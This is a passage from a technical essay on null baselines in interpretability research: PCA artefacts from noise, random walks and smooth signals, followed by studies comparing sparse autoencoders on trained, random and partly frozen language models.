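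The same noise can hide real components. According to *Optimal principal component analysis of STEM XEDS spectrum images*, a paper on electron microscopy, PCA can detect a real component that adds variance λ\* to noise of variance σ² only if λ\* is at least σ²√(*p*/*n*). In the example with 4,000 samples, the threshold is 0.5. A researcher can't distinguish a weaker component from the noise components by inspecting the plot.

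So far the samples have been independent. A random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step, produces a much more striking pattern. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that for a long walk in very many dimensions, the share of the variance in the *k*-th principal component is:

share of component k = 6/(π²k²)

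The first principal component of a high-dimensional random walk explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Three components out of thousands account for 83% of the variance, even though the process has no preferred direction. The position along the *k*-th component follows a cosine that completes *k* half-cycles over the walk. The walk moves smoothly from one extreme to the other along the first component, and goes out and comes back along the second. Plotting these two components against each other gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

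The regularity comes from the large number of dimensions. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost exactly perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length. The variances and the path that PCA returns depend only on the distances and angles between the data points, so they look the same for almost every long random walk in such a space. The *k*th component's share of the variance falls as 1/*k*² because a random walk is red noise and each component picks out one frequency.

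Researchers often use PCA to draw the path that a network's weights take during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared such paths with random walks. They trained ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, and recorded the weights at every step in three stretches of 1,500 steps, at the beginning, middle and end of training. The plots strongly resembled those of a random walk. The share of variance in each component was also similar, except that the first component's share was larger than in a random walk, particularly at the end of training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein take this larger share as a sign that the network keeps moving in a consistent direction for long periods.

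A random walk also produces a smooth curve, so a smooth curve in a plot of training isn't evidence of an orderly learning process. The excess variance in the first component is better evidence, and the researchers could recognise it only because they knew how much variance to expect there from a random walk.

The same mistake is possible with activations. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the activation moves along a path from layer to layer. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* describes plots of such paths in which one component grew with depth while another peaked in the middle layers and then fell back. A random walk produces the same two curves, which people had read as two behaviours of the network. In a comment on the post, a reader notes that if a process really develops in stages, PCA tends to line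 those stages up with the turning points of the curves, so a parabola does not rule out real structure.

Economists have met this problem in data with far fewer dimensions, when using PCA to look for common factors behind many series, such as prices and output. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, show that a few components account for nearly all the variation in series that behave like random walks, even if the series have no common factor. Standard criteria for choosing the number of factors then wrongly indicate that common factors exist.

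*Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) extends the result from exact random walks to series that slowly return to an average, whatever the ratio of the number of series to the number of time points. The paper also describes an early warning from the economist Harald Uhlig, who examined 245 quarterly series from 1980 to 2007. Uhlig generated artificial series that were just as persistent but independent of one another. PCA gave almost the same explained variance for both sets, which led him at first to suspect an error in his code.

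Smoothness alone can also produce waves. Dyer and Kording's article is a commentary on a 2023 paper by Maxwell Shinn about "phantom oscillations", which appear when PCA is applied to signals that are smooth or shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a simple case. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same single bump of activity, but slightly earlier or later than the others. A shifted bump is approximately the original bump plus a small multiple of its slope:

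z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

The bump's slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. PCA needs one component for the bump and another for the slope, and larger shifts add components with more cycles. No neuron oscillates, and without the shifts one component would be enough. Dyer and Kording note that most things in the world change slowly over time and space, so many unrelated datasets will have similar wave-like components.

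### Parallel analysis and surrogate data

The classical test for principal components is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965. The researcher generates many random datasets of the same size as the real one, runs PCA on each, and averages the variance of the components at each rank. The researcher then keeps a real component only if its variance exceeds the random average for its rank. Many researchers use the 95th percentile of the random values instead of the average.

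In the example with 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 samples, the first component must have a variance above about 2.25 to stand out from noise. A popular rule of thumb, which keeps every component with above-average variance (above 1 here), would accept several hundred components of pure noise.

A common variant shuffles the values of each variable separately instead of generating new ones. This keeps the distribution of every variable but destroys the correlations between them. A reader of *The purposeful drunkard* suggests such a permutation test for interpretability and says it does not seem to be common practice there.

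This test would give the wrong answer for a random walk, however. Shuffling a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions turns it into independent noise, whose first component accounts for about 0.2% of the variance. The first component of the original walk accounts for 61%, so it passes easily. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the order of the points is irrelevant, but slow random drift is enough to produce that result.

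The null model should therefore keep the smoothness of the data. One way to do this is with surrogate data. The researcher takes the Fourier transform of each series, shifts the phase of every wave by a random amount while keeping its amplitude, and transforms the result back. Each surrogate has the same power at every frequency as the original series, and so the same autocorrelation. The shifts must be drawn separately for each series. If all series receive the same shifts, the correlations between them don't change, and PCA returns the same variances as it did for the original data.

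These surrogates are suitable for testing whether several series share a component, but not whether a single series has an unusually strong cycle, because the surrogates contain the same cycle with the same power.

Fourier surrogates also work badly for data that drifts. The Fourier transform treats a series as if its end joined its beginning, but a random walk usually ends far from where it started. The first component of a high-dimensional random walk explains 61% of the variance. In the surrogates, that share splits between a sine and a cosine, with about 30% each, so the original walk's first component would appear twice as strong as chance allows. For such data it is safer to simulate series with the same persistence, as Uhlig did.

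### How far the comparison between EMD and SAEs goes

SAEs and EMD both guarantee the form of their components and fit them to the data, but they differ in ways that affect what the noise baseline should be.

Unlike EMD, an SAE can fail to reconstruct its input, so its reconstruction error is informative. On random vectors with 768 dimensions and equal variance in all directions, an SAE that uses 32 of its 16,384 latents at a time cannot explain much more than 54% of a vector on average, however long it trains. It can choose the 32 latents in about 10⁹⁹ ways, but any given choice has less than a one in 10⁹⁹ chance of explaining more than 54% of a random vector. If such an SAE explains 80% of a network's activations, the activations must have some structure. That structure may be as simple as a few directions with high variance, and training the network need not have created it.

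An SAE also learns its directions from one set of activations and can then be tested on new ones. If its latents only fit accidents of the training sample, the reconstruction gets worse on the new data. EMD has no such check, because it computes new components for every series. But testing on new data does not help with properties that the method guarantees, because a TopK SAE is just as sparse on new inputs and a new random walk has the same cosines as the old one.

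A formula gives approximate thresholds for EMD on white noise, but the output of an SAE depends on its size, its sparsity, the training run and the spread of variance in the activations. In practice, researchers have to measure an SAE's baseline by training further SAEs on a null model.

The biggest difference between the null models is that white noise has no oscillations to discover, while a language model with random weights still passes on some of the patterns in its input text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists SAEs among the methods that give plausible explanations of random networks. Some of the latents in such a network may still describe real patterns in the text, and they are misleading only as evidence of what the network has learned.

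## Can sparse autoencoders tell a trained network from a random one?

The scores that researchers usually report for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly don't distinguish a trained network from a random one. SAEs fitted to language models with random weights reconstruct activations almost as well as SAEs fitted to trained models, and their latents get similar automated interpretability scores. The latents differ more in what they respond to. In a random network, most latents seem to respond to a single token each, while a trained network also has latents for patterns that cover many different tokens.

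The most detailed evidence comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025). An early version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, is a claim about the metrics rather than about SAEs.

### Five versions of each network

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 32 on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text and had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, from 32,768 for the smallest model to 262,144 for the largest.

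They compared five versions of each network. The versions differ in their embeddings (the vectors the network looks up for each token before the first layer) and in the weights of their layers.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random, at the trained scale |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, but fixed for each token | Random, at the trained scale |
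| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Fresh noise at every position | Learned |

Heap and colleagues made the re-randomised versions by drawing new weights for each matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. This keeps the scale of each matrix but destroys the arrangement of its entries, and so removes whatever the layers had learned. If the learned embeddings are kept, related words can still have related vectors. Randomising the embeddings as well removes those relations, but a word such as "small" still has the same vector wherever it occurs. This is also true of the step-0 network, though its weights can differ a lot in scale from the trained ones.

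The control keeps the trained weights and replaces the input. Each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so the network receives no information about the words in the passage. A description such as "active on legal terms" then cannot predict activations, and scores should be near chance if the scoring works properly. The control is therefore a good check for leaks in the scoring, but it is an easy baseline to beat.

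### What the scores show

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described the 100 sampled latents and judged the marked tokens in the fuzzing test. Heap and colleagues plotted the share of correct marks accepted against the share of wrong marks accepted at every cut-off, and used the area under this curve as the score. The curves for the trained and random networks were close together at every model size, and the control's curve was well below them, near chance.

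Depth and model size affected the scores at least as visibly as training did. Scores fell in later layers of the 410-million-parameter model but did not generally fall in the one-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, the trained network's scores dropped in the later layers. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control, perhaps because a larger SAE can have more specific latents.

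The similarity held when Heap and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a billion training tokens instead of 100 million, varied the number of latents and the value of *k*, and ran the smallest model with five seeds. They also trained deliberately poor SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and *k* = 4. These SAEs explained clearly less variance than the full-sized ones, but their automated interpretability scores were similar. The scores did drop sharply in the deeper layers when the SAEs were severely undertrained, on a million tokens.

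Noise in the scores could still hide a small gap between trained and random networks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran an automated interpretability score five times on one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The mean was 0.839 and the standard deviation was 0.004, so a difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least about 0.016. Heap and colleagues used different software and only 100 latents per SAE, so the difference needed in their experiment may well be larger.

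Chanin's audit also suggests that the score distinguishes poorly between SAEs even when no random network is involved. Four variants of one SAE design, each trained from three seeds on the same trained network, differed too little in score to rule out chance. Korznikov and colleagues found that other metrics were similarly insensitive, since SAEs with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

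The reconstruction results are much like those for the descriptions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with the same *k*, relative size and amount of text on Pythia-70M and on a version with random weights and learned embeddings. Explained variance averaged 0.75 for the trained network and 0.71 for the random one, and the ranges across layers overlapped almost entirely. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, explained variance was often far lower for the control than for any other version. Reconstruction error also tended to grow with depth in the control, while it shrank in the others.

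The re-randomised networks resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 network did, particularly in the total activity of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights is the cause. If so, comparing the trained network with the step-0 network mixes two effects of training, the change in scale and the learning of structure, and the re-randomised networks are a cleaner test of learned structure.

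### Why loss recovered says nothing here

Loss recovered depends on how much a reconstruction worsens a network's predictions, but a random network's predictions are already useless. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and assigning them equal probability gives a loss of about 10.8.

Suppose a random network has a loss of 10.90 with its real activations, 10.91 with the SAE's reconstructions and 11.00 with the activations set to zero. The reconstructions raise the loss by 0.01 and the zeros raise it by 0.10, so the SAE recovers 90% of the loss. If the zeros happened to give a loss of 10.85, which is better than with the real activations, the same formula would return 120%, and neither percentage is evidence about the SAE.

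Lan and colleagues report this kind of misleading result. Their SAEs scored 1 on the random Pythia-70M and between 0.78 and 0.94 on the trained one. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the SAEs preserved the random network's behaviour perfectly and the trained network's less well. Heap and colleagues therefore interpret this metric only for the trained network.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the similar scores concealed different kinds of latents. To check this at scale, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. They took the passages on which a latent is most active and computed the share *p*ᵢ of its total activation that falls on each token *i*. The token entropy is:

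H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits. One whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. One with 90% of its activity on "Development" and 10% on "Authority" has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

In the trained networks, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more general properties of the text. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The control had high entropy at every layer because its latents respond to noise and so activate on arbitrary tokens.

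High entropy alone therefore doesn't indicate that a latent represents an abstract concept. For the largest model, Heap and colleagues plotted each latent's entropy against its interpretability score. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse scores. The trend was weaker in the trained network, which also had a group of latents with both high entropy and high scores that an average over 100 latents does not reveal. These latents respond to many different tokens and still fit a description, so they are the best evidence in the experiment that training added something.

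Samples published by Heap and colleagues from the largest model illustrate the difference. A latent from the step-0 network is active on "trainers", whether the word means people who work at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. One from a re-randomised network responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A latent in layer 8 of the trained network responds to "Development" in names such as "Economic Development Authority", and also to "Authority". But the trained sample also includes a latent for "Security" that looks as simple as those from the random networks, and another that is active on an odd mixture of punctuation and code.

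Entropy also does not capture some of what a trained network learns. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one SAE that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A latent that is active only on "the" in mathematical writing has the same entropy, 0, as one that is active on every "the", but only the first requires the network to recognise the subject of the text. The gap in entropy between trained and random networks may therefore understate the real difference.

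### Why sparse structure survives random weights

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the high scores of random networks. The text may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may create such structure themselves.

Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few feature directions, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* is a sparse code. Multiplying by a weight matrix *W* gives:

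Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

For any *W*, learned or random, only the directions change and the code *z* stays the same. If *W* is invertible, replacing the encoder matrix *E* with *EW*⁻¹ and the decoder matrix *D* with *WD* (with zero offsets) turns a perfect SAE for *x* into a perfect SAE for *Wx* without further training. Each latent is active on the same inputs as before, so any description of it remains equally accurate.

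The three-arrow cloud from the first section shows this in two dimensions. Stretching the plane to twice its width changes the arrows' lengths and the angles between them, but each point stays on its own arrow, so three latents can still reconstruct the cloud exactly.

The input to a language model is an extreme case of such a code. A token's embedding is one column of a large table, so *z* has a single 1 and about 50,000 zeros. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the embedding is still part of it at the last layer, even if all the layers are random. An SAE can recover the embedding with one latent per token, and the SAEs for the larger Pythia models have more latents than there are tokens in the vocabulary. This would explain why random embeddings work almost as well as learned ones, and why the control, which gives tokens no consistent vectors, fails.

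The matrix argument does not apply to nonlinear functions such as ReLU, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with two layers of weights and a ReLU between them. In the simplest experiment, they generated 10,000 points from three features squeezed into two dimensions. The strength of each feature followed a heavy-tailed distribution, so one feature usually dominated and the points formed visible arms. The arms were still visible in the output and had fewer points between them, so the random network had apparently made the structure clearer.

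In a larger experiment, Heap and colleagues used data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. For comparison, they generated normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They trained SAEs on both datasets and on a random network's outputs for each, then compared how much variance the SAEs explained at each level of sparsity.

The data with real features was much easier to reconstruct sparsely than the noise before passing through the random network, but only slightly easier afterwards. If the network had only preserved sparse structure already in its input, most of that difference should have survived. Instead, its outputs allowed fairly sparse reconstructions whatever the input was. Word vectors and Pythia's learned embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network, which is further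 evidence that preservation alone does not explain the results.

This does not prove that random networks create sparse features, because a random layer can also make data easier to reconstruct by concentrating its variance. Suppose we multiply normally distributed noise, with equal variance in many dimensions, by a square matrix of independent random numbers. The result is still normally distributed and contains no sparse features, but the half of its directions with the most variance now holds about 89% of the total. An SAE can reconstruct such data better by covering those directions. Reconstruction at a given sparsity cannot distinguish this effect from that of sparse features, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in full-sized networks.

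A randomly initialised network may also preserve some information about a token's position in the passage. If a random attention layer averages the vectors of *n* earlier tokens with roughly equal weights, the length of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the output still carries a trace of the position. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which discusses the results above, one researcher describes a latent that follows a token's position and states that no SAE would find such a latent in a randomly initialised network, which is probably too strong a claim.

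### Controls that do show a difference

Bricken and colleagues had already encountered the scoring problem in 2023, in the shuffled-weights experiment described earlier. They report in an appendix that latents from the shuffled network had a higher median automated score than those from the trained one. The scores fell into two groups. Single-token latents were more common in the shuffled network and scored very well, because even their weak activations tracked the token. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, while those from the shuffled network scored about as well as ordinary neurons.

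A human rater, who did not know which items were latents and which were neurons, favoured the trained network. However, the rating scheme gave credit for sensible effects on the output, which a network with shuffled weights does not have. In a separate test, Claude used a latent's description to judge which tokens the latent makes more likely. Median accuracy was 74% for latents from the trained network and 50%, or chance, for those from the shuffled one. The descriptions were based mostly on text where the latent was active. Claude also saw the latent's ten strongest output tokens, but the test excluded these.

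The thread's contributors use the same facts to defend SAEs. They argue that a latent for one token is the easiest kind to describe and predict, so good scores are easy to achieve and the fault lies with the scoring method rather than the SAE. The published samples support this only in part, because even a simple latent can be described wrongly. Llama described the "Stark" latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, when the correct description is a single word.

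Board games allow a stricter test because the researcher knows in advance what a good latent should capture. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on language models that had learned from transcripts of chess and Othello games. They checked the latents against facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on F3. One of their measures, coverage, scores each fact by how well the best latent predicts it, then averages the scores.

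A post about this work, *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, compares the best coverage at layer 6 in the trained networks and in randomly initialised versions of them. The SAEs on the trained networks did substantially better. Choosing the best of many latents inflates coverage for both, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

The facts being tested partly explain why this test succeeds where the automated score fails. In Othello, a move can change the colour of discs elsewhere on the board, so the owner of a square depends on the history of the game. A latent that tracks only one move can show that a square is occupied, but not who owns it now. But individual neurons in the trained Othello network did quite well without an SAE, so the test is good evidence that the network learned to track the board and weaker evidence that an SAE is needed to discover this.

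Lan and colleagues compared latents across networks instead of scoring them one by one. They ran the same text through two networks, paired the latents whose activity was most strongly correlated, and tested whether the decoder directions of the paired latents had a similar geometry. Their main measure ignores rotations, because two networks may represent the same features along different axes. Similarity between the base and chat versions of one Gemma model was 0.84, compared with 0.008 for random pairings. Between the trained and random versions of Pythia-70M, similarity was very low at every layer.

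If patterns in the text were enough to produce the high similarities between trained networks, they should also have made the random network resemble the trained one. This control is sensible, but the evidence from it is weak. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs with low correlations or no shared top tokens, leaving about 1%. They also trained their SAEs on only 100 million tokens, and two such SAEs trained on the same trained network with different seeds had an average same-layer similarity of just 0.376. Part of the low similarity between the random and trained networks may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the random weights.

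All these controls use small or older networks. The largest network is the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from 2023, and the supporting experiment by Lan and colleagues uses only the smallest Pythia model.

### Does an SAE describe a random network correctly?

A defender of SAEs can reply that the method made no mistake. The random network's activations do contain the identity of each token, and a latent that is active on "Stark" correctly identifies it, whereas the dead salmon's brain contained no response to the photographs. Random layers can also make some tasks learnable, a capability that Heap and colleagues describe as surprising. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) train only the embeddings and leave everything else random, so the network can learn only tasks that its random layers already make possible.

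This reply is a convincing defence of the SAE for single-token latents, but a less convincing one for the others, because Bricken and colleagues could not make much sense of them. Accepting it also means giving up the inference that makes high scores interesting. If accurate descriptions are the correct result for a random network, they cannot show that a trained network has learned the properties described. To show that, a researcher has to point to latents that a random network lacks, such as those with high entropy and high scores.

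A latent can also matter in a trained network even if it has a counterpart in a random one. The trained network needs information about the current token to predict the next one, so it may well use a feature that was available before training. A single-token latent can also group together several more specific features. Bricken and colleagues found latents active on every word beginning with the token "P". In larger SAEs, these split into many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the output.

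Testing whether the trained network uses such a latent requires interventions. A random network is little help as a baseline for these, because changing its activations only replaces one meaningless prediction with another.

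## Do learned directions do better than random directions?

Learned directions do better than random ones, but the two differ only slightly on some standard scores. To measure the difference, researchers keep the trained network and hold part of the SAE at random values. This shows how well an SAE can score without finding the network's learned structure, whereas a random network shows how well it can score when there is no such structure to find.

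An SAE with random directions reconstructs activations much worse than one with learned directions, and is worse at changing a model's answers in a controlled way. Its latents still detect concepts fairly well, and language models can still describe many of the latents accurately. One reason is that the scores for detection and description do not use the decoder directions.

### Recovering known features

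Nobody knows which features a language model has, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so a perfect SAE would have one latent for every feature. They measured each feature's cosine similarity to the nearest decoder direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and treated values above 0.8 as a good match. With 3,200 random directions in place of the decoder's, the nearest one to a feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35.

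The test covered TopK and three other types of SAE. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some inputs use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input from smaller subsets of its latents, which pushes general features into the first latents.

In the easier setting, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%.

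Those last percentages weight rare and common features equally. With this frequency distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Korznikov and colleagues report that the SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, so TopK probably missed little of the activity. The other three types missed at least 40% of it, which is still a serious failure.

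They could still reconstruct the data fairly well because there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 latents out of 3,200, and the data has only 100 dimensions. The counting argument that capped explained variance at 54% for random vectors in 768 dimensions caps it at about 97% here, so an explained variance of 71% is no evidence that the directions are right.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK does better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also call its success an artefact of the artificial data, because partly random TopK SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones on a real language model. That conclusion is doubtful because it relies on scores that they themselves argue do not measure recovery.

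SAEs also fall short on more realistic artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if a general one such as "dog" is. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and measured how well each latent detected its closest feature using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs did best, at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

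In the same benchmark, one type of SAE improved at reconstruction while getting worse at recovery. A matching pursuit SAE picks latents one by one, always choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained. It reconstructed the data better than any other type of SAE but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, the SAE's explained variance rose while its recovery got worse, because its more flexible search was exploiting accidental overlaps between feature directions.

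The two groups disagree about which type of SAE is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench with 20 active latents, TopK had the best average match to the true features, at 0.64, and Matryoshka the worst, at 0.31. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, so neither ranking is settled. In Korznikov and colleagues' run, the types that reconstructed better also generally recovered more, so explained variance can be informative for comparing similar SAEs. It fails as an absolute standard and for comparing SAEs that search for latents in different ways.

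### Three partly random SAEs

For a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the missing ground truth with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the offsets.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions. Training can still adjust the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.
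- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The researchers based the soft-frozen version on an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. The researchers therefore suspected that SAE training mostly makes small adjustments to a random dictionary instead of finding new directions.

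They trained all versions on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where each activation has 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time. The random directions were either uniform, so that every direction was equally likely, or matched to the covariance of real activations, so that they pointed more often in directions where activations vary most.

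The table gives averages over three seeds. Probing measures how accurately a classifier detects a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the one or five most relevant latents. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others intact. For example, transferring some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French.

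| SAE | Random directions | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, fully trained | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | Uniform | 0.430† | 0.669† | 0.768 | 0.562† |
| Frozen decoder | Covariance | 0.570† | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554† |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Uniform | 0.785† | 0.659† | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | Uniform | 0.475† | 0.638† | 0.731 | 0.641† |
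| Frozen encoder | Covariance | 0.112† | 0.609† | 0.682 | 0.400† |
| JumpReLU, fully trained | – | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| Frozen decoder | Uniform | 0.457† | 0.702 | 0.771 | 0.591† |
| Frozen decoder | Covariance | 0.578† | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551† |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Uniform | 0.789† | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Frozen encoder | Uniform | 0.609† | 0.635† | 0.747 | 0.623† |
| Frozen encoder | Covariance | −0.017† | 0.652† | 0.720 | 0.423† |

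† marks values significantly lower than those of the fully trained SAE of the same type (one-sided Welch test, p < 0.05). The paper gives no significance marks for probing with five latents.

### Do the baselines match trained SAEs?

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline in their table does so on every metric. Their headline comparisons, with the baseline score first, are 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing score comes from a frozen decoder, which scores only 0.55 on causal editing, while the causal editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.66 on probing.

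The researchers' significance tests are also evidence against the word "match". They compared five baselines with the trained SAE, for two SAE types at each of layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The baselines scored significantly lower on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21, and on causal editing in 20. In one comparison the baseline had collapsed, with zero explained variance and probing at chance, but leaving it out hardly changes the proportions.

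The remaining comparisons do not show equality either, because with three seeds the test can detect only fairly large differences. At layer 12, the gap between 0.721 and 0.692 on probing is not significant, but given the variation between seeds, it would have needed to be about 0.04 to reach significance. For probing with five latents, however, the same Welch test applied to the published averages and standard deviations gives p < 0.05 for all ten baselines at layer 12.

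Causal editing needs its own baseline. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the targeted fact and always preserves the others. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53. Editing barely worked with learned directions in those 20 comparisons, so they provide little evidence about random ones.

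At layer 12, the trained SAEs score about 0.72, which is 0.22 above an edit that does nothing. The frozen decoders score only 0.05 to 0.09 above that baseline, so they lose more than half of the useful effect. Only the soft-frozen decoder performs about as well as the trained SAE, and its editing score is not significantly lower in any of the six comparisons.

The interpretability scores are harder to judge. GPT-4o-mini wrote and tested descriptions of 200 latents from each BatchTopK SAE. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, but each figure comes from a single run. In a similar test with 200 latents, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs on the same SAE, so the 0.02 gap could easily be noise. The frozen encoder did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, though some of these still seemed to respond to abstract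 concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. The evidence supports this narrower claim, because an SAE with severely restricted directions can also reach a probing accuracy of 0.70 or an interpretability score of 0.88. Such scores therefore do not show that an SAE has learned the right directions.

### How much a nearly frozen direction can learn

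The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, so the argument depends heavily on whether its directions are really random. Korznikov and colleagues argue geometrically that they are. In 2,304 dimensions, the directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given starting point form a cap on a sphere. The chance that a particular target falls inside any of the 73,728 caps is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that these SAEs are very unlikely to align with meaningful features beyond chance.

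The probability is correct, but it only concerns a close match, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to the target. A direction can learn a lot without getting that close. Let *r* be a random starting direction and *y* a target at right angles to it, both of length 1. The SAE can move the direction to:

w = 0.8r + 0.6y

This vector also has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with the starting point is 0.8, which satisfies the constraint. Its cosine similarity with the target is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021, so a similarity of 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above chance. The best of 73,728 untouched random directions would reach a similarity of about 0.09 with the target.

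Every latent can make such a move towards any target at right angles to its starting point. Using the latent that happens to start nearest to the target raises the cosine similarity slightly, to about 0.67. If four equally active latents move towards the same target, their target parts add up while their random parts mostly point in different directions. The sum of the four has a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the target, and with ten latents this rises to about 0.92.

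Korznikov and colleagues also showed how much this freedom helps by tightening the constraint on the BatchTopK SAE from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.95. At 0.95, a direction can reach a similarity of only 0.31 with a perpendicular target, but that is still about 15 standard deviations above chance.

| Decoder | Largest similarity to a perpendicular target | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
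|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully frozen, uniform | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Held at 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Held at 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Held at 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Probing and editing scores barely fall as the constraint tightens, which the researchers take as further evidence that the scores are insensitive. But compared with fully freezing the decoder, allowing even the smallest movement closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance and about 75% in causal editing. This suggests that small learned changes to the directions matter a great deal for these two scores. Probing with one latent does not improve at all, which fits the view that it measures something other than the decoder directions.

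The soft-frozen decoder results show that an SAE can perform well even when no single latent closely aligns with a feature, which is a problem for researchers who label or edit latents one at a time. These results do not show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

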